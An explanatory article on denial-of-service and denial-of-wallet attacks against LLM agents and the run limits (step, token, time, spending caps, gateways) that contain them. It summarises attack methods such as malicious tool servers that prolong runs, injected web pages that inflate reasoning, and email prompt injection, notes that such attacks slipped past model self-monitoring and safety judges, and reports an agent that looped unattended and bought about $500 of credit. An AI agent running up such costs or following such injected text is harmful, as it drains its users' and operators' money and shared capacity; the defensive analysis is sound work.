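# Denial of service and run limits in LLM agent runtimes, and why they are kept apart from integrity

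## What an agent run consumes and what security asks of it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that puts the model in a loop with tools. The model's output names an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. People use agents to repair code, sort mail, book travel and query company databases. The agent runtime is the software around the model that calls it, executes the tools and keeps the history. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final answer or an earlier stop.

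Every pass through the loop uses resources, and the loop itself doesn't limit the number of passes. A run can therefore use far more than its task needs, either by accident or because someone wants it to. In computer security, the deliberate case is called denial of service, an attack that exhausts the resources a run or a shared service needs, so that its legitimate users go without. The usual remedy is a run limit, a cap on steps, tokens, time, tool calls or money that the runtime or a layer below it enforces. Most research on agent security has instead studied how to keep outsiders from steering an agent into actions its user never asked for.

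### One run, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same loop as its coding product Claude Code, describes a small run in which the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The runtime sends the model this request, the developer's standing instructions, and a description of each available tool. The model first outputs a request to run the test suite. The runtime runs it and appends the output, three failures, to the history. The model's second output requests two files, the source code and the tests. Its third requests an edit and then another test run, in which all the tests pass. Its fourth is plain text reporting the fix, which ends the run after four passes through the loop and five tool calls.

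The context is the text that the runtime passes to the model in one call. Its length is measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write and in which providers bill. The instructions, the tool descriptions, and every tool call and result stay in the context from one pass to the next. The runtime therefore sends the report of the three failures to the model again on each later pass, at a reduced price where the provider caches repeated text.

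*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces the agent loop to a few lines of pseudocode. On each pass, the runtime queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes, and only finishing ends the loop. A basic agent finishes when the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's guide to its agent kit, *Running agents*, has the same rule and treats output as final when it is text of the desired type with no tool calls. A run therefore normally ends when the model writes a final answer, but nothing guarantees that it ever will.

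The runtime still has final control, because a tool call in the model's output is only text until some program acts on it. Costa and colleagues let the application decide whether to execute a requested call, and the application can also decline to make another pass. OpenAI's runner raises an error once a run exceeds a set number of turns, and Anthropic's kit ends the run with a distinct error result when it reaches a cap on turns or spending. A cap of two turns would have stopped the test-fixing run just before the edit, so the user would have paid for the diagnosis without getting a repair. Anthropic says that with no cap, the loop runs until the model finishes, which suits a narrow task but can take a long time on a request such as "improve this codebase".

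### What a run uses, and who pays

Tokens are the easiest resource to see. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence against resource exhaustion, counts the input and output tokens of every model call in one ledger, including calls made to supervise a run or recover from a failure. It separately limits the number of calls, the time each call may take and the size of tool results, and sets a deadline for the whole run. A token count alone would not be enough, because a slow database query takes time and machine capacity but uses no model tokens while it runs. Its result becomes tokens only when the runtime adds it to the context of the next model call.

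| Resource | How a run uses it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Input and output of every model call | The holder of the account with the model provider |
| Tool calls | Searches, queries, commands, messages | Whoever pays the tool's fees, and the owner of the system behind the tool |
| Time | Waiting for the model and the tools | The user who waits, and the operator whose machine stays busy |
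| Memory | Server space for the context of each run in progress | The owner of the hardware and everyone who shares it |
| Money | The sum of the metered charges | The account holder, who is often not the user |
| Shared quotas | Requests and tokens that count towards a provider's rate limit | Other users of the same account |

The person who starts a run is often not the one who pays for it. A customer who talks to a shop's support agent, for example, spends the shop's money. An organisation that owns its hardware gets no per-token bill, but a large run still uses electricity and leaves graphics processors (GPUs) without enough memory for other work. Much of that memory goes to the key-value cache, a working store that the model server keeps for each text it is processing and that grows with the text's length.

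### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. In the third, an intruder stops an authorised user from reading or changing information, even if the intruder can do neither. Its examples of denial of use include crashing the system, disrupting its scheduling algorithm, and firing a bullet into the computer. The goals of preventing these three violations are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability.

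An example from Costa and colleagues shows how the goals apply to an agent. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send the mailbox's top message to the stranger's address.

Confidentiality is the goal that information reaches only people entitled to it, and it fails when the stranger receives the message. Integrity is the goal that untrusted parties cannot cause unauthorised actions or changes. It fails as soon as the stranger's text makes the agent send an email the user did not want, even one with nothing secret in it. Availability is the goal that authorised users get the service when they need it. It fails if the stranger's email only makes the agent reread the mailbox over and over until the user gives up. Nothing leaks and nobody receives a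 wrong message, but the manager gets no summary.

The stranger's instruction is a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the weakness to the single context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email in one sequence of text. Separators mark where each part begins, but the model processes everything together, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

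Prompt injection is a common route to all three kinds of harm, but availability can be harmed without it. Chen and colleagues include oversized tool results among their attacks. A huge document makes every later model call longer even if the model follows no instructions in it, so a defence that stopped every injected instruction would not prevent this attack.

### Overconsumption with and without an attacker

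Some runs waste resources without any attacker involved. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. In one of their test tasks, the request already named the channel to use in Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model still called a tool to list the channels. One extra call uses few resources, but repeated unnecessary calls in an open-ended task with no cap can add up to a large bill. Since no attacker is adapting to the operator's countermeasures, a limit set from past experience has a fair chance of containing this waste.

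In a second situation, an attacker raises the bill while the task still succeeds. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a tool server that returned the correct result only after a long series of needless, wordy calls. They tested it on six models with two collections of tool-use tasks. In the most extreme combination, Mistral Large on the BFCL benchmark, average output per query rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens with an honest server to 57,255. In 78.2% of queries, the attack worked and the user still got a correct answer, compared with a success rate of 83.8% with the honest server.

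The factor of 658 is so high in good part because the baseline was only 87 tokens. The researchers used simple queries that need a single tool, in a simulator with canned tool results. An agent that normally uses 50,000 tokens on a task would not use 658 times as many under the same attack. The absolute averages, roughly 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per query across all the combinations, probably transfer better to other settings. Chen and colleagues count such an attack as successful even if the agent completes its task, because the excess cost is itself the damage. An attack that makes the victim pay for needless metered work is a denial of wallet, whether or not the service stops.

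Other attacks do stop the task or the service. Zhou and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which hostile inputs drove agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, which often made the task fail. An attack can also slow other people's tasks. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports that while its attack ran, a harmless workload on the same hardware processed about half as many tokens per second on average, and 64.6% fewer in one of the worst cases. Peak use of the key-value cache rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%. The user whose agent called the malicious server still got a correct answer, but also a large bill.

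*Clawdrain* (2026), a study of token exhaustion in agents built on the OpenClaw software, criticizes evaluations for rarely measuring resource consumption separately from task completion and answer correctness. The separation matters because a test that scored only final answers would record most of the runs in *Beyond Max Tokens* as ordinary successes.

### Who the attacker may be

The attacker may be a user, since anyone who can send a request to a company's agent controls the task and can ask for something expensive. Saltzer and Schroeder considered this the biggest complication in a general-purpose system with remote access: the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Designs against prompt injection often leave this attacker out. Costa and colleagues, for instance, assume that the user's messages are trusted, which is reasonable when the threat is a stranger who abuses the user's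 authority, but less reasonable when the user can run up a bill that someone else pays.

An attacker who writes a web page or an email controls much less. They wait for an agent to read the text and see neither the model's input nor its output, though some effects of the tool calls may be visible from outside. Chen and colleagues assume a stronger outsider who can manipulate tool outputs, documents, database records, error messages and intermediate results. This attacker still cannot alter the token ledger or the budget rules, or bypass the gateway that every model and tool call must pass through.

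Each time an agent calls a tool, the tool's operator can return an answer that prompts another call. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker with only this power, who runs a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and cannot change the model, the agent's software or the user's request. Part of the attack is in the server's description of its tool. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so this attacker falls partly outside the threat model behind their guarantees. *Clawdrain* adds a second kind of attacker, the author of a third-party skill, which is a package of instructions that a user installs and that stays with the agent across tasks.

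### Two kinds of control

Research has covered the three goals unevenly. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 aimed at integrity, four at confidentiality and two at availability. Of 41 papers on defences, all protected integrity, 17 also protected confidentiality, and none protected availability. Wang and colleagues searched for work on prompt injection and the security of LLM agents, which biases the counts. They stopped on 20 October 2025, so later papers such as *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Bounded Autonomy* are not included. Still, the search terms are unlikely to be the only reason that none of the 41 papers protected availability, since Costa and colleagues, whose design is among them, name higher operating costs as a possible aim of an attacker. The two basic policies they describe check whether untrusted data influenced a tool call and who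 may read what it sends out, but neither counts calls.

Commercial runtimes also separate permissions from limits on consumption. In Anthropic's kit, a developer sets which tools the agent may use in one group of options, and how many turns it may take or dollars it may spend in another. An agent with standing permission to read files can read the same file a thousand times without breaking a permission rule. Chen and colleagues make this separation a principle of their design. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, while a separate trusted component controls what it may consume.

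Fifty years ago, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly listed denial of use beside the other two violations but devoted their paper to mechanisms that control access to stored information. They warned readers that this focus gives a narrow view of security and that "a narrow view is dangerous". Permission rules, which set what an agent may do, and run limits, which set how much it may do, sit in the same runtime and act on the same stream of calls. Why, then, do designers handle them separately?

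## How accidents and attacks make a run expensive

A run can become expensive partly because the cost of each model call depends on everything that came before it. The hundredth call has to process the results of the previous ninety-nine again. A permission rule can be applied to each tool call separately, since an agent that may read a file once may usually read it again, but a long series of small, permitted actions can still produce a large bill even when no single action looks expensive.

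### How the bill grows with the number of calls

Suppose that the first model call of a run has an input of P tokens, and that every tool call returns a result of T tokens, which the runtime adds to the history. The second model call then reads P + T tokens, the third reads P + 2T, and call number N reads P + (N − 1)T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, add up these inputs and get the total for a run of N calls:

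N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term covers the starting text, which the model reads N times. The second term covers the tool results. The model reads the earliest result N − 1 times, once on every later call, and the latest result only once.

With a starting text of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each, a run of ten calls reads 20,000 tokens of starting text and 45,000 tokens of results, or 65,000 in total. A run of 100 calls reads 200,000 tokens of starting text and 4.95 million tokens of results, or 5.15 million in total. Ten times as many calls use 79 times as much input. The starting text accounts for half of the input in a run of five calls and less than 4% in a run of 100.

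The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also joins the history, so a real run with these values would read somewhat more. It also assumes that the context can keep growing, but every model has a maximum context length, and many runtimes replace older history with a summary before reaching it. From then on, the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of calls, though each call still reads a long context.

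Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated text. For the model Mistral Small 4, Zhang and colleagues list $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.015 for cached input and $0.60 for output. At those prices, the input of the 100-call run costs 77 cents without a cache and 9 cents with a perfect cache, which recognises every repeated token. The cache only multiplies the price of repeated text by a constant, so the formula still contains the square of N. Even with a perfect cache, the 100-call run costs 37 times as much as the ten-call run.

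Caches also miss in practice. In a test of 20 sessions with each of two providers, caching halved the bill at Mistral but saved only 0.9% at Groq, where 2% of the input came from the cache. An operator who budgets for the cached price can therefore underestimate the bill by a large factor, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the total cost of a run by multiplying each call's input and output tokens by their prices and adding up the results. More calls, longer contexts, and longer outputs can all raise this total. These quantities also interact. An extra 1,000-token result adds 99,000 input tokens if it comes after the first call of a 100-call run, but only 1,000 if it comes just before the last call.

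### Accidents without an attacker

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes an accident that happened to him. He had used OpenAI's coding app Codex for months at low cost. After a software glitch erased his Codex chats, he reinstalled the app and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then went into a loop, reviewing the same data over and over.

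The agent ran on a remote computer while its owner was travelling in Europe with a poor connection, and he didn't check on it. OpenAI kept charging him $5 for new credit, more than 20 times on some days. The charges came to just under $500, and he got no refund.

Prepaid credit normally works as a crude run limit, because the agent stops when the money runs out. Albergotti had unknowingly removed that limit, because the app could buy more credit automatically and he had never capped how often. It took roughly 100 purchases to reach the total, each small enough to look ordinary. Why the loop started is less certain. The explanation that the agent had taken its prompt too literally came from Codex, which had also written the prompt. The case isn't unique. Zhang and colleagues cite a catalogue of 63 incidents in which LLM agents overran their budgets.

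*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, storage, command line and access to the chat service Discord. Some of the researchers made ordinary requests, and others tried to break the agents, including by exhausting their resources. One of the eleven case studies covers loops that waste resources, and another covers denial of service. The researchers selected the cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it does.

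A run can use tokens even when nobody is asking for anything. The agents in the experiment ran on OpenClaw, which by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and which puts the agent's instruction files into the context on every turn. An idle agent with a context of 20,000 tokens would therefore read 960,000 tokens a day.

Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents rarely used the scheduler to pursue a goal independently and asked their owners for instructions instead. Agents may therefore consume more on a runtime with a reliable scheduler than they did in this experiment.

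### Why a cap on each call does not bound the run

Deliberate attacks on metered computing predate LLM agents. Zhang and colleagues trace the term "denial of wallet" to research on cloud services that bill for each execution of a program. *Breaking Agents* (2024) is among the earlier papers on attacks that send LLM agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. Users would probably notice many of these attacks when the task failed.

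Other attacks make a model write or reason at great length in a single call. *ThinkTrap* (2026), as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, got long outputs from commercial models through ordinary API access, the same access a hostile user would have. Its researchers separately showed that the attack slowed down their own model server.

The usual protection against such attacks is a maximum output length for each model call. This limits the output of a single call, but not the number of calls in a run. If the cap is M tokens, n calls can still produce n times M tokens.

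In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues capped output at 16,384 tokens per call. They first reproduced Overthink, an earlier attack that inflates the reasoning in one call. It stayed below the cap, averaging up to about 13,000 tokens per query. Their own attack used the malicious tool server to spread the output over several calls, so it reached averages of roughly 57,000 to 90,000 tokens. With a budget of six tool calls, the theoretical maximum was 98,304 tokens, and the averages were 58% to 92% of that maximum.

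The bill would probably be larger than these figures suggest, since Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens. If the model writes 10,000 tokens in each of six calls and the runtime keeps them all in context, the model rereads a total of 210,000 tokens over the later calls and the final answer. That is three and a half times the output, though input tokens are usually cheaper. An operator with its own hardware pays for the extra tokens through electricity. Running the ToolBench queries on Llama 3.3 used 5.6 watt-hours with honest tool servers and 3,159 watt-hours under attack.

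Most tasks still succeeded under the attack, but the share varied by model. On ToolBench with Llama 3.3, 96.2% of queries ended in both a successful attack and a correct answer, against 98.1% correct answers with an honest server. For a version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model, the figures on the BFCL benchmark were 76.3% and 95.4%. Some of that gap may be queries where the attack failed and the user still got a correct answer, so the attack may have spoiled fewer tasks than the full gap would mean.

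Zhou and colleagues asked the agent's model to watch its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models judge the complete record of each run. All three flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because the text followed a plausible procedure at far too great a length but contained nothing dangerous or off-topic for a content filter to find. In *AI risk and resilience* (2026), Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, advises security teams to set alerts for sudden jumps in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate a prompt injection or a denial-of-service attempt. An attack like that of Zhou and colleagues should change this ratio, but one that starts small and grows slowly might not cause a sudden jump.

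### Slow reasoning, loops and faulty agent software

An attacker can also try to make a run take longer. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks. The attack has to get the agent to open a web page the attacker controls. The page gives the model a hard reasoning problem, and because the page's text stays in the history, it also affects how much the model reasons in later steps. The agent still completes the user's task.

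With Llama 3.1, the attack increased the shopping agent's time on a task from 30 seconds to 325 seconds and multiplied its reasoning tokens by 9.7. The agent's accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95% without the attack. Across the three agents and the models in the main tests, the attack and its variants multiplied reasoning tokens by about 3 to 11. Li and colleagues treat a wrong result as a failure of the attack, because an agent that makes an obvious mistake may stop early or fall back to a simpler procedure, which uses fewer resources.

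The attack doesn't always succeed. When the attacker had full access to the model's internals, the best version got the agent to open the page in 89% to 95% of attempts. With only API access, in tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rate was 39% to 58%. Once the agent opened the page, the text on it worked only some of the time. Li and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate overall success, which comes to about 48% for a shopping agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also discuss filtering out irrelevant material and limiting reasoning, but conclude that these defenses can interfere with difficult legitimate tasks and still miss an attack that adds a little delay at a time.

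In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that tools referring to each other in a circle multiplied token use by up to 142. They also describe *AgentDoS* (2026), in which researchers used automated testing to steer inputs towards risky parts of agent software and found 36 vulnerabilities that exhaust resources, spread over 16 of 20 open-source agents. This result is a better indication of how common the problem is than the size of any single attack, because it comes from a set of existing programs. It does not measure how much money an attacker could make each program spend.

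### What a malicious tool adds to the bill

Zhang and colleagues focus on the input that a run rereads. Their attacker controls a remote tool that the agent is already allowed to call, and doesn't need passwords, access to the victim's files or control over the model. The tool's answers are correctly formatted and look relevant, but they are longer than necessary and encourage another call.

The researchers tested six variants. Four enlarged the tool results in different patterns over time, one spread extra calls across several tools, and one made the model write more. The main dataset has 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, which used Mistral Large, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

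Zhang and colleagues could calculate prices for 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones, and none cost more than $3.40 at list prices. The median attack session cost 72 cents, and 51 of the 69 cost more than 10 cents. The most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. Much of the gap between the factor of 14,293 and these small costs comes from using the first call as the baseline. The requests that started the sessions had only 2 to 10 tokens, so the first calls were probably short. A session whose first call has 100 tokens reaches that factor with 1.4 million tokens of input, while one whose first call has 2,000 tokens would need almost 29 million.

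A single user may not mind losing a few dollars, but a company can call the same compromised tool in many sessions. At the study's average prices, 10,000 sessions would cost about $8,200 under attack and $140 without one. The average for harmless sessions comes from only nine sessions, so the ratio between the two totals is uncertain.

Harmless sessions also reach large factors, because the model rereads the history in any run with several calls. Their median factors ranged from 1 to 55 across the model families, and one GPT-4o session reached 209. On Llama 3.3, the simplest attack had a median factor of 39.8, slightly lower than the 42.3 for harmless sessions. All nine runs with that attack ended within two turns. A variant that started with small results and enlarged them later averaged 386 on the same model, because the agent kept going for longer.

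The damage was closely related to the length of the session. Across combinations of model family and attack, the factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues also cut 44 recorded attacks short after two, three or four turns. In the complete records, the more vulnerable group of models had about four times the factor of the less vulnerable group, but after the cut only about one and a half times. In a separate comparison where every session had exactly four tool calls, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as a harmless session, so a malicious tool that can't prolong the run may add very little.

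To measure how much the kept history adds to the cost, the researchers ran 144 new sessions across 12 tasks, two kinds of tool results, two providers and three policies. Under these policies, the runtime either kept all earlier tool results, deleted them, or replaced them with short summaries of facts that ordinary software produced without another model call. When the tool results mostly added bulk, keeping them all cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than deleting or summarizing them.

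Deletion saved money, but on tasks that needed information from earlier steps, the agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider. With compression, they succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. Compression therefore looks like the better policy, at least where software can tell which facts a task needs, which is easier with structured records than with a long web page.

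The increase of 21.2% to 35.9% is tiny compared with a factor of 14,293, but the two aren't directly comparable. The percentages isolate the effect of one policy in very cheap sessions, where the typical difference was about a hundredth of a cent. The factor combines the effects of long sessions, long results and a short first call. According to the cost formula, the share of cost due to kept history should grow as a run gets longer, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a run of 100 calls.

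### Stopping the attack without stopping the task

Zhang and colleagues also tested limits on the amount of input, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls, and the money spent. The runtime checks all four limits before it sends the next model call. The team replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 replays.

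A recording can't adapt to a limit, so the researchers also wrote seven sequences knowing the thresholds. Under the moderate setting, which caps spending at $0.10, the most expensive sequence reached $0.105 before it stopped. It exceeded the cap because the runtime can measure the cost of the last call only after the call finishes.

Most of the protection came from the check on growth. Without it, five of the six attack variants cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. The check raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 harmless test cases.

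The fixed limit on tool calls allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls, so it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The researchers then made this limit depend on how fast the history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the spending cap still cut off 7. The four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used the 60 workflows to design the rule, so the workflows aren't an independent test of it.

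A further experiment compared two ways to cap spending. With a fixed cap of $0.10, an agent using Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 tasks, and the cap interrupted nine. The second cap also started at $0.10, but it rose when the runtime verified that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. With this cap, the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, and the cap interrupted none.

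| | Fixed cap | Cap tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | $0.10 | $0.10, then $0.13 and $0.16 after verified milestones |
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the cap interrupted | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The successful policy also had a higher ceiling, so the link to progress may not have caused the whole improvement. A fixed cap of $0.13 or $0.16 might have let many of the same tasks finish, but the researchers didn't test one. The order of the sessions also mattered. With the fixed cap, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that version ran first, and 9 of 12 when it ran second and could benefit from a filled cache. With the cap tied to progress, it completed 11 of 12 in either position.

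A progress rule can add protection against a run that spends money without getting anywhere. A higher fixed cap would let a looping agent spend the extra money too, while a progress rule would prevent this. The rule works only if software outside the model can check the milestones. Each task in the experiment had ten milestones and one exact correct answer, but a request such as "improve this codebase" has neither.

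Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public repositories with MCP servers or the code that connects them, and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in 71, or 1.9%. None had all four. A manual check confirmed the classification of 20 repositories with such signs and 20 without.

The scan is weak evidence of how well agents in use are protected. The researchers argue that the runtime should enforce the limits, since only the runtime has access to the task, the budget and the complete history. A tool server without a spending cap may well serve a runtime that has one. The scan also can't detect limits that a company sets in its account with the model provider. It mainly shows that operators shouldn't rely on tool servers to enforce limits. Other researchers can't yet check the experiments because the team, citing the risk of misuse, hasn't published its code or data.

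### Why the factors are not comparable

The studies report each attack's effect as an amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by a baseline. They count different resources and use different baselines, so a larger factor doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Study | Resource | Baseline | Largest factor | Absolute scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | The same queries with an honest tool server | 658 | 57,255 tokens instead of 87 |
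| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a whole session | Input of the first call in that session | 14,293 | At most $3.40 in any session |
| Li and colleagues | Visible reasoning tokens per task | The same agent without an attack | 11.2 | 350 seconds instead of 38 |

The example from the cost formula shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose an attacker stretches a run from ten calls to 100, with the same starting text and tool results as before. The total input is then 2,575 times that of the first call, but the ordinary ten-call run already reaches 32.5 times by that measure. Compared with the ordinary run, the attack multiplies the total input by 79, and the input cost by 37 if both runs use a perfect cache.

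For an operator, the most useful figures are the increase over what the same task normally uses and the absolute amount in tokens, seconds or money. Li and colleagues come closest to providing these for time. Zhou and colleagues also compare identical queries, but their 658-fold increase starts from a very low baseline of 87 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' factor is useful for studying how history accumulates, but it is a poor guide to how much an attack adds to normal usage.

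The results also depend on how closely the experiments resemble real use. The simulator that Zhou and colleagues used can show how a model reacts to a manipulative tool, but not whether a provider's rate limit would interrupt the run, the runtime would summarise the history in time, or a user would give up waiting. More realistic tests may give much smaller factors. For *Clawdrain*, which ran on OpenClaw with a real model API, Zhang and colleagues cite an increase in tokens of six to seven times, and about nine times when the attack failed in a costly way. Because the baselines differ, it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to realism.

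Experiments can underestimate the damage too. Zhang and colleagues sent their live sessions to commercial model providers but limited turns and spending for safety, so an unprotected run could cost more than their maximum of $3.40. The accident that Albergotti describes cost far more, mostly because it went on for so long with nobody watching.

The main results come largely from older models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which adds further uncertainty. Newer models might recognise a pointless procedure sooner, or they might follow it for longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark of attacks through MCP in which models that were better at using tools were sometimes less robust, so operators have little reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

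## How runtimes count and stop a run

Each run limit counts one quantity, and a run can use little of that quantity but a lot of another. A limit's effect also depends on when the runtime checks the count against it and whether several agents share it at once.

### Overruns in public projects

The catalogue of 63 budget overruns that Zhang and colleagues cite comes from *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026). Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, including the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Out of 167 candidate reports, Khan kept 110 that stated a loss in dollars or tokens, described how the failure happened, or contained a maintainer's acknowledgement. Of these, 63 are users' reports of actual overruns, 28 are maintainers' acknowledgements that a limit was missing or broken, 14 are requests for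 a limit, and five are borderline.

A second person then labelled each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, without seeing the first labels. The two raters agreed on 89% of 113 reports. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837. When two raters sorted the 110 reports into eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. Khan separately grouped the reports into 63 incidents, 28 acknowledged gaps and other categories, but the raters did not score that grouping. Their agreement therefore supports the labels more than it supports the exact figure of 63.

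The group sizes are only a rough guide because agreement on mechanisms was low. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports, is retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing action. Another 22 reports concern the visibility of costs, 12 concern a missing budget function, and 11 concern handing work to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. The largest single loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days.

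Khan found no case where a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a search for reported overruns was unlikely to find prevented ones. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search words and found similar reports in 12. Only one person coded this sample.

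### What each limit counts

A step cap limits the number of passes through the loop. It needs no price list, and it stops an agent that keeps repeating a cheap action. But it doesn't limit the size of each pass. In one report on the Mastra framework from Khan's catalogue, a single call to a model that observes the run used up to 2 million tokens.

Khan also ran an agent that kept retrying a task, with a cap of 20 steps in LangGraph, five in CrewAI and four in AutoGen. Spending exceeded $0.02 in all 30 runs with each framework. In a similar test with a limit of $0.0054, the highest spending was almost 14 times the limit. Step caps don't guarantee that spending stays within a limit, but Khan tested them because operators use them for that purpose.

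A model can request several tool calls in one step. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each call can bring both a fee for the tool and the token cost of reading its result. In a simple count, a one-word lookup counts the same as a search that returns a whole database table. A cap that is too low also stops legitimate work, as Zhang and colleagues' fixed limit did.

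A token cap limits the total input and output tokens of all model calls in a run. It is easy to confuse with the limit on a single call's output. Docker Agent, a runtime configured through a file, uses the name `max_tokens` for both, as Docker's *Budget* explains. Someone who sets the wrong one may limit the length of each answer but leave the run's total tokens uncapped.

Token caps also differ in which tokens they count. Guild, a platform that hosts agents, doesn't count tokens that the provider reads from or writes to its cache. The 100-call run from the cost formula in the previous section reads 5.15 million input tokens. With a perfect cache, at most 101,000 of them would count towards Guild's cap. At Mistral Small 4's prices, the uncounted tokens would make up 83% of the input bill. Guild also has a setting that raises the cap for large jobs, and warns that 20 billion input tokens would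 cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A time limit can catch a slow or stuck tool that a token cap would miss. Guild ends an agent's turn after an hour by default and terminates the command in progress. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so that a session doesn't expire while the user is away. Docker's limit doesn't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started, so a tool that never returns could outlast it. Time limits do little against fast spending, since an agent with many sub-agents can run up a large bill in minutes.

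An agent's own program can get stuck in a tight loop and fill the server's memory without calling the model, so neither a token cap nor a spending cap would stop it. Guild stops such a program after 10,000 consecutive steps without a pause.

A spending cap accounts for price differences between models and for output costing more than input, but it depends on a correct price list. Anthropic's kit estimates costs from a bundled price table, and Anthropic warns that the estimate can differ from the bill when prices change or the installed version doesn't recognise a model. Docker treats a model with no listed price as free unless the operator enters one. Its cap covers only model responses, so it wouldn't count an outside database's fee per query.

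Anthropic's kit also lets developers limit how many sub-agents work at once and how deeply they nest. Without such limits, the number of agents can grow quickly. If every agent may start five others, down to a depth of three, a run can have 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each agent has a separate budget of $0.50, the run could cost $78. Docker avoids this by making all agents that use the same named budget share a single spending limit. Limits on sub-agents don't stop a single agent that is stuck in a loop.

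A rate limit caps use within a period, such as calls per minute. It protects a shared service from surges, but a run making one call per minute would pass almost any rate limit and still make 1,440 calls a day. AWS recommends slowing calls when overall use is high and cutting off individual runs that get out of control. It also recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day.

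### Where the check can sit

The agent loop is the natural place for detailed limits because it has the task, the complete history and every tool result. But a bug in the loop can disable its own limit, and every program that spends from the same account needs its own check.

A gateway is a separate server through which agents send their model calls. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes one that caps the number of calls and the dollars spent in each session. The gateway can cover agents written in different languages and running on different machines. To add up a run's calls, it needs a session identifier on each one, and operators can set it to reject calls without an identifier. It can't count calls that an agent sends directly to the provider with another key.

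The model provider can refuse further calls from an account that has reached its spending limit. Khan considers such a limit stronger than anything in the customer's own software, because a faulty agent can't bypass it. But an account limit can't divide money between two sub-agents, and it doesn't cover spending with another provider. Khan therefore recommends using both, with a budget for each agent inside the provider's limit.

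The operating system can stop a process that uses too much memory or processor time. This can contain a runaway tool on the local machine, but it does little to limit expensive calls to a remote model, because the agent's machine spends most of each call waiting.

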